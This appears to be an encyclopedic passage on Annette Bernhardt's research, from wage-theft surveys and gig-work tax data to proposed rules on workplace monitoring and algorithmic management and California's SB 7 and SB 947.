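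The two patterns overlap, because immigrants often hold the jobs that pay cash. To separate them, the researchers built statistical models using traits of the job, including industry, occupation, pay arrangement and company size, and traits of the worker, including gender, race, immigration status and education. They measured how much each set of traits improved the models' predictions when added to the other. Job traits improved predictions 4 times as much as worker traits for minimum wage violations, 10 times as much for overtime violations and nearly 13 times as much for meal break violations, but only 1.8 times as much for unpaid work outside the shift.

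These ratios probably overstate the importance of job traits somewhat. Industry and occupation together have more than two dozen categories, which gave the job traits more ways to fit the data, and the ratios do not correct for this. The models also do not show that paying cash causes underpayment. An employer who already plans to underpay may choose cash because it leaves no record. Either way, an inspector can use the pattern to decide which businesses to visit.

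In *All Work and No Pay*, Bernhardt, Spiller and Polson (2013) used the same data to argue more broadly that breaking the law had become one part of a strategy of competing through low labor costs. Bernhardt and her co-editors had made much the same argument in *The Gloves-Off Economy*. The survey gives this some support, because employers who spent more on their workers were also more likely to obey the law. Among workers whose employers offered health insurance, 13 percent earned less than the minimum wage, compared with 29 percent of the rest.

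*Employers Gone Rogue* (2013), a companion article by Bernhardt, Spiller and Theodore, examined why employers in different industries break different laws. Garment and textile factories had one of the highest minimum wage violation rates, at 43 percent, but the lowest rate for unpaid work outside the shift, at 48 percent. Home health care had the opposite pattern, with rates of 12 percent and 88 percent. Bernhardt and her coauthors suggested that an industry's violations depend on its product market and institutions, the supply of workers, and the weakness of penalties and enforcement.

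The contrast between these two industries fits that account. Garment contractors compete on the price of each piece and often pay their workers by the piece, so pay for a slow hour can fall below the minimum wage. Nearly all the home care agencies in the survey paid by the hour and by check, which makes a low hourly rate easy to spot. They can more easily save money by not paying for the half hour a care worker stays after the shift to help a client into bed.

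In every industry, an employer who only has to repay the missing wages when caught pays no more than one who obeyed the law, even if inspectors catch every case. Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA?*, compared the expected cost of breaking the law with the profit from it. When the Labor Department detects a typical willful violator of federal wage law, the employer must pay the back wages but faces additional penalties only in some cases.

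### How reliable are the figures?

The most detailed criticism concerns the sampling. Scott-Curtis (2024), in *Design and Analysis of a Novel Respondent-Driven Sampling Methodology*, a master's thesis in statistics at UCLA, argued that the choice of seeds was a significant problem. The seeds were active and influential workers whom the researchers already knew, so their friends were probably unusual too. In theory this bias fades as recruitment moves from friend to friend, but it often takes more rounds than a survey can manage. Scott-Curtis's supervisor was Mark Handcock, Bernhardt's co-author from the 1990s, who had sat on the survey's national advisory board.

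Workers may also recruit colleagues who have the same bad employer, and ten interviews from one restaurant contain less information than ten from different restaurants. The margin of error on the 26 percent figure would be about 1.3 percentage points if all 4,387 interviews were independent, but about 2.7 points if they carried only as much information as 1,000 independent interviews.

Bernhardt and colleagues had tracked who recruited whom and reported no strong clustering by employer, industry or experience of violations. This is a good response to concerns about the margin of error, and even doubling the margin would leave the main finding intact. It is less reassuring about the seeds, because nobody knows which way they biased the results. Activists' friends may know their rights and avoid the worst employers, or they may have become activists because an employer cheated them.

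The survey also relied on workers' memories, without payroll records to check them. For this reason, the researchers limited the main questions to the previous week and warned that their figures for the past year were less reliable. Small errors still matter because so many people earn close to the minimum. A Los Angeles worker who earned exactly the $8.00 minimum for 40 hours, but remembered working 42, would appear to have a violation. But such errors cannot explain most of the result, because 60 percent of the workers with a minimum wage violation were underpaid by more than $1 an hour. Those workers alone made up about 16 percent of the whole sample.

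The survey covered three cities in one year, so its results can't be generalized to the whole country. All three cities were in states with minimum wages above the federal level, so some pay that broke the law there would have been legal elsewhere. *Wage and hour violations in urban labour markets*, by Milkman, González and Ikeler, reports minimum wage violation rates of 29 percent in Los Angeles, 24 percent in Chicago and 22 percent in New York. It attributes the higher rate in Los Angeles to the city's industries, its many unauthorized immigrants and California's stricter laws. The survey's timing is less of a concern because the researchers finished their interviews before unemployment rose sharply in late 2008.

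A skeptic could also object that an advocacy organization published the report and that the advisory boards in Los Angeles and New York included unions, among them locals of the Service Employees and the Teamsters. Such groups helped the researchers reach workers who would not have trusted a university, but they also had an interest in finding violations. Even so, the researchers declined to estimate whether unions reduce violations, because the few union members in the sample worked in a handful of industries, which would have biased the comparison. Their recommendations, which included stronger rights to organize, went further than the survey's evidence.

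### Later estimates

Economists have since studied underpayment with ordinary government data. In *Understanding “Wage Theft”*, Clemens and Strain (2020) used the Current Population Survey to study how underpayment changes when the minimum wage rises. They found that it increased by an average of 14 to 22 percent of the wage gains workers received, or $14 to $22 for every $100 in extra pay. This supports the argument that stricter rules lead to more evasion, although the gains were several times larger than the added underpayment. They also found some evidence that enforcement affects how much employers underpay.

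In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) used a newer survey that measured violations directly. They found violations among 38 percent of retail and food service workers, including 31 percent with serious violations involving the minimum wage, overtime or unpaid time. The drop from 68 to 38 percent is not evidence of progress since 2008, because the newer survey covers fewer industries and about half the workers behind the older figure had missed rest breaks under California law.

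The two surveys agree more closely on how rarely workers seek help. Weil and his co-authors found that about a quarter of workers with violations complained, mostly to management, and only 1.4 percent went to a state or federal agency. Yet about 64 percent of the federal Wage and Hour Division's enforcement actions begin with a complaint, according to NT Lakis' *DOL Seeks OMB Approval for National Worker Survey on FLSA Compliance*. An agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations. *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* made the same argument in 2009, recommending that inspectors target high-violation industries and work with unions and worker centers.

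### Wage-theft laws and a national survey

The report appeared in 2009, while worker centers and their allies were campaigning for stronger state laws against wage theft. New York passed its Wage Theft Prevention Act the next year. It is unclear whether the survey led to the law, since campaigners also had lawsuits, state investigations and earlier studies to draw on. *Deterring Wage Theft*, a study of state policies and compliance with the minimum wage, cites both the 2009 report and *Employers Gone Rogue*.

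The 2008 survey's influence on the federal government is easier to document. The Department of Labor's 2024 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* cited the finding that two-thirds of workers had a pay violation and proposed a National Worker Survey to measure violations across the country. The department planned to interview 4,000 people chosen from address lists and another 4,000 recruited through respondent-driven sampling. Its document on testing the questions, *National Worker Survey* (2024), describes adapting several of them from the 2008 survey and replacing paper coupons with electronic ones.

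Scott-Curtis studied a similar design in which the seeds are a random sample from address lists instead of the researchers' contacts, and cannot recruit anyone from their own workplace. The approach looked workable in simulations, though the calculations still needed improvement.

The department hired the research company Westat for the project in 2022, under a contract that runs until August 2027. In March 2026 the department asked the White House budget office to approve the survey, and the public had until April 27 to comment.

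## The move to research on workplace technology at Berkeley

The 2008 survey left out independent contractors. Bernhardt later studied them at Berkeley, then turned to the software that employers use to manage both employees and contractors. Her work on technology had begun with the bank studies of the 1990s.

### Two banks and their tellers

Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues (2001), in *It's Not Just the ATMs*, compared jobs and pay at two American banks that were restructuring and adopting new technology. Their evidence came from on-site interviews between 1997 and 1999. College-educated employees earned more after the changes. The results for lower-skilled staff, especially tellers, differed between the banks because their managers had chosen different strategies.

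Once cash machines handle most withdrawals, a bank can train its tellers to open accounts and arrange loans, or it can cut them to part-time and leave them counting cash. Hunter and colleagues concluded that technology gives managers a chance to reorganize work but does not determine what happens to jobs and pay.

The higher pay of college-educated bank staff fits the job-skill mismatch explanation of inequality, but the different outcomes for tellers do not. As with the hotel case studies, two banks are too few to show which strategy was more common.

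### How many people do gig work?

Hiring contractors instead of employees was one of the evasions that *The Gloves-Off Economy* described, and apps such as Uber made it much more visible. According to the UC Berkeley Labor Center's *What Do We Know About Gig Work in California?*, 8.5 percent of California's workforce were contractors in their main job in 2016, but the Center had no reliable data on people who did contract work on the side.

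*Independent Contracting, Self-Employment, and Gig Work* (Bernhardt, Campos and colleagues, 2022) filled that gap with California tax records from which the state had removed names. Employers report wages on one form, clients and platforms report payments to contractors on others, and self-employed people report their own income and expenses. The researchers linked these forms for each person. They counted anyone who made a profit from contracting or self-employment, except people who deducted wages for staff, who probably ran small businesses. To find gig workers, they looked for payments from a list of platforms that included Uber, Lyft and TaskRabbit.

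Among working Californians aged 18 to 64, 14.4 percent had some income from contracting or self-employment in 2016, and about half of them also had wages from a regular job. Only 1.4 percent had income from a platform, and more than half of these workers got at least 85 percent of their earnings from a regular job. The share with any contracting or self-employment income had barely changed from 14.0 percent in 2014, although the platform share had grown from 0.3 percent.

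Low earners were the most likely to rely on contracting. In the bottom three tenths of earners, between 12 and 24 percent relied mainly or entirely on it, compared with less than 4 percent in every tenth above the median. Median earnings for the year were $12,500 for people with only contracting income and $38,400 for people with only wages. Tax forms do not record hours, so some of that difference may come from contractors working fewer hours.

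The records also miss unreported income, such as cash paid to a cleaner. The platform figure for 2016 is more reliable, because the largest platforms sent tax forms that year even to people who had earned little. Some of them may not have done so earlier, which would exaggerate the growth since 2014. The study ends before the pandemic, when grocery delivery expanded quickly.

Given the 1.4 percent figure, a law that covered only platform work would have missed about nine in ten of California's contractors, as well as every employee whose manager used similar software.

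### Who decides what technology does

In 2017 the magazine *Boston Review* ran a forum on basic income, a regular payment to everyone that some supporters see as an answer to automation. Bernhardt (2017) replied with an essay that the Labor Center published as "Beyond Basic Income." She criticized progressives for a "near-fatalistic acceptance" of the path technology was taking, and argued that the public should help decide which technologies companies develop and how employers use them.

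The essay's proposals ranged from modest to ambitious. Governments could tax companies that automate or deskill jobs and spend the money on retraining. Unions could bargain over new equipment, as the West Coast longshoremen did in the 1960s and 1970s, when they accepted shipping containers in return for job security and pensions. The most ambitious proposal was to use the public funding behind much early research to give workers and communities a say before a product exists. Bernhardt admitted that this would take enormous political power, but pointed out that a basic income would too.

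Testimony in 2019 put the case against predictions of mass unemployment more systematically. Bernhardt, in *Beyond automation*, the slides for that testimony, made three points:

- **Tasks are not jobs.** Software that fills in a nurse's records does not replace the nurse.
- **Feasible does not mean adopted.** A restaurant may keep its waiters even if a robot could carry the plates, because customers prefer people or the robot costs too much.
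- **Technology also creates jobs.** Online shopping closed stores but filled warehouses.

Bernhardt listed other things technology can change, including who gets which jobs, how safe those jobs are and how closely managers control the work.

The 2017 essay said that "fleets of omniscient robots are decades away." Progress since then has made that look too relaxed, at least for work done on a computer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5 percent of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3 percent on the same index for one of its new models. These are whole projects, so the distinction between tasks and jobs now protects a freelance designer less than it did in 2019. The index does not cover physical work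 such as cleaning hotel rooms.

The points about adoption and new jobs have held up better so far. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that data center construction had added 319,000 jobs above trend. But a count of layoffs leaves out people whom companies never hired, and construction jobs may not last.

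Bernhardt has continued to reject the idea that job loss is inevitable, which she and Khan called a "profoundly defeatist and disempowering narrative" in November 2025. They objected to the phrase "AI is going to automate all our jobs" because it leaves out the companies that design the technology, the investors who fund it and the employers who introduce it. Their argument is about who makes the decisions, so faster progress in AI does not refute it, although it leaves less time to act on it.

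### Data and algorithms at work

Much of Bernhardt's recent work concerns people who keep their jobs but work under closer control. It covers electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Electronic monitoring is the collection of data on workers through software, cameras, sensors or location tracking. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, evaluate, discipline or dismiss them.

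Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman (2022), in *General Comments by the UC Berkeley Labor Center*, urged the White House to include workers in its plans for AI policy. They attached their November 2021 report, *Data and Algorithms at Work*, which gives examples from industries including call centers, home care, restaurants and trucking. One system coaches call center staff to sound more empathetic during calls. Another schedules shop assistants based on estimates of how much each one sells.

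The report warns of discrimination, injuries from faster work, deskilling and job loss, lower pay, more contract work, obstacles to union organizing, and the loss of privacy and autonomy. Some of these are familiar problems in a new form. For example, timekeeping software can deduct time for a meal break the worker never took, the kind of wage violation the 2008 survey measured.

The authors interviewed workers and experts, read software vendors' marketing and reviewed other people's research. This method is good for learning what employers can do with the tools and how some workers experience them, but it cannot measure how many workers are affected. Vendors may also exaggerate what their products do. The authors described the trend as emerging and considered discrimination, especially in hiring software, the best-documented harm.

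Better data on workplace monitoring were hard to find. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng (2023) noted in *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Request* that the main federal business survey had no direct question about monitoring. In a separate survey of 10,000 retail and food service workers, recruited through Facebook advertisements, 80 percent said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work. A review of 94 studies provided stronger evidence that electronic monitoring increased stress. Most of the evidence on union organizing concerned what the products could do, not whether they had stopped anyone from joining a union.

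### The proposed rights and duties

Bernhardt and colleagues proposed nine sets of rules.

| Area | Proposed rights and duties |
|---|---|
| Scope | The rules cover employees, contractors and job applicants, and every employment decision that software makes or assists |
| Disclosure | Employers tell workers and regulators what systems they use, what data they collect and how they use the results |
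| Worker data | Employers collect only what the job requires and never sell it; workers can see, correct and download their data |
| Electronic monitoring | Employers monitor only for core business tasks, safety or legal duties, never off duty or in restrooms, and never with facial recognition |
| Algorithms | Employers do not use software that harms health or predicts emotions or personality, and do not rely mainly on software to hire, fire, discipline or promote |
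| Discrimination | Employers test for unequal effects, even if the software does not use race or gender |
| Organizing | Unions can bargain over the systems; employers cannot use them to find or punish organizers |
| Impact assessments | Employers check for harm before and during use, with workers' help; regulators can halt harmful systems |
| Enforcement | Agencies investigate and audit; workers can sue, and employers cannot retaliate |

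Some warehouse systems can already send human resources an automatic dismissal notice, according to Bernhardt and colleagues. In a hypothetical warehouse, packers must scan 100 items an hour. One packer scans 100 an hour for seven hours of each shift but only 36 in the eighth, at a station with a faulty conveyor. The packer's average is 92, so after two weeks the system sends a dismissal notice.

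Under their proposals, the employer would have had to check beforehand whether 100 items an hour was safe, consult the packers and send the results to a regulator. It would also have had to tell the packers what the scanners recorded and how the scores could affect their jobs. When the notice arrived, a manager would not have been allowed to rely mainly on the score. The shift supervisor, if asked, would probably have mentioned the conveyor. If the manager had dismissed the packer anyway, the packer could have seen the data, challenged the decision, complained to an agency or sued.

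A packer who was simply slower would have less protection. The manager could review the case properly and still dismiss the packer, whose best argument would be that the quota was unsafe.

### Why call them labor standards?

Minimum wage law applies even to someone who would accept less, because a person who badly needs a job is in no position to bargain. Bernhardt and colleagues applied the same reasoning to technology. A packer who refuses to carry a scanner will probably lose the job, so clicking "I agree" is not meaningful consent. They therefore wanted rules on workplace technology in employment law instead of consumer privacy law, which also barely covers injuries or pay. Covering contractors would stop employers from escaping the rules by reclassifying workers.

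The same authors developed the argument in *The Data-Driven Workplace and the Case for Worker Technology Rights* (Bernhardt, Kresge and Suleiman 2023), which again called for a set of "21st-century labor standards." The paper appeared in the *ILR Review*, the academic journal that had also published the banking study.

*Data Laws at Work*, a *Yale Law Journal* article by other scholars, similarly argues that data laws should follow older workplace regulation and restrict harmful practices instead of merely exposing them. Bernhardt and her co-authors wanted laws to both restrict and expose such practices.

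The comparison with wage law also suggests that the proposed rules would be hard to enforce. Many employers in the 2008 survey broke even the minimum wage rule, which is fairly easy to check. It is much harder to check whether a manager relied "mainly" on a score. The proposals for audits and lawsuits are meant to address this, but agencies would need staff who understand the software.

### The 2025 bills and the veto of SB 7

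By November 2025 the Labor Center's guide to legislation covered more than 350 bills and laws on technology and work. Khan and Bernhardt found three main trends in that year's state bills: regulating monitoring and algorithmic management in every industry, protecting particular occupations from replacement, and requiring a human to make the final decision.

Some narrower measures became law. Illinois barred community colleges from replacing faculty with AI, and the city of Long Beach limited automated checkouts. None of the broad bills on monitoring and algorithmic management became law. California's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, came closest. The legislature passed it in September 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

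In the veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated use of such software could harm workers in some cases. But he thought the bill's restrictions were too broad and that it would impose unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even the most innocuous tools. He also pointed to new rules from the state's privacy agency. Khan and Bernhardt said the agency had significantly weakened those rules in response to opposition from the technology industry.

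Business groups also complained about the cost of such laws. Supporters replied that employers could send notices automatically, when they hire someone and once a year after that. This answers only part of the objection, since a human review takes a manager's time. If a warehouse dismisses 200 people a year and each review takes an hour, the reviews take up about a tenth of one full-time job. For a large warehouse, that cost is small compared with the harm of firing someone by mistake.

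The objection that the bills are too broad is stronger. A broad definition of automated decision-making could cover a simple program that ranks sales staff. Khan and Bernhardt defended broad definitions because employers could otherwise claim that their software only assisted a manager, even if the manager approved every recommendation without reading it.

Critics also worry about losing useful tools. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, wanted policy to speed up the adoption of workplace technology while limiting its harmful uses. Bernhardt and her co-authors accept that some tools help workers. Hotel cleaners, for instance, carry panic buttons to summon help if a guest attacks them. The 2021 proposals would allow this but would not let employers use the same device to track a cleaner's speed all day. The review that Bernhardt and colleagues cited also found "little evidence"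 that electronic monitoring improves performance, so employers may lose less than they expect by giving up some of it.

### What SB 947 requires

Newsom signed a revised bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explained its terms before the signing. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate its output, notify the worker when announcing the decision and, on request, describe the data behind it. The law also bans retaliating against workers who use these rights, and penalizing workers because software predicts they will exercise their legal rights. According to Tobey and colleagues, no other state had a similar ban on relying solely on software.

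In the warehouse example, SB 947 would stop the automatic dismissal and give the packer a way to find out about the low hour, but it would not change the quota. The 2021 proposals went further. They covered hiring, scheduling and the pace of work, and would have barred employers from relying mainly on software, even if a manager confirmed the result.

Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. One restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and another limits the use of AI to read workers' emotions. Both resemble rules that Bernhardt and her co-authors proposed in 2021. According to Merchant, one of the bills Newsom vetoed would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

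Bernhardt, who welcomed the signing as a breakthrough, also told Merchant that much more remained to be done.

### Influence or agreement?

The similarities do not show that Bernhardt's research produced the laws. The Labor Center tried to influence federal policy by sending its proposals to the White House in 2022 and 2023, but that is not evidence that it affected legislation in California. Bernhardt and colleagues also built their 2021 framework on proposals from lawyers, academics and worker advocates, with help from a California working group. A union and the Labor Center could therefore support the same rule without either having taken it from the other.

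The evidence of the unions' role is more direct. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947, and Johnson reported that labor leaders had warned that Newsom's decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Bernhardt also credited the unions, telling Merchant that they had "put the first big stake in the ground."
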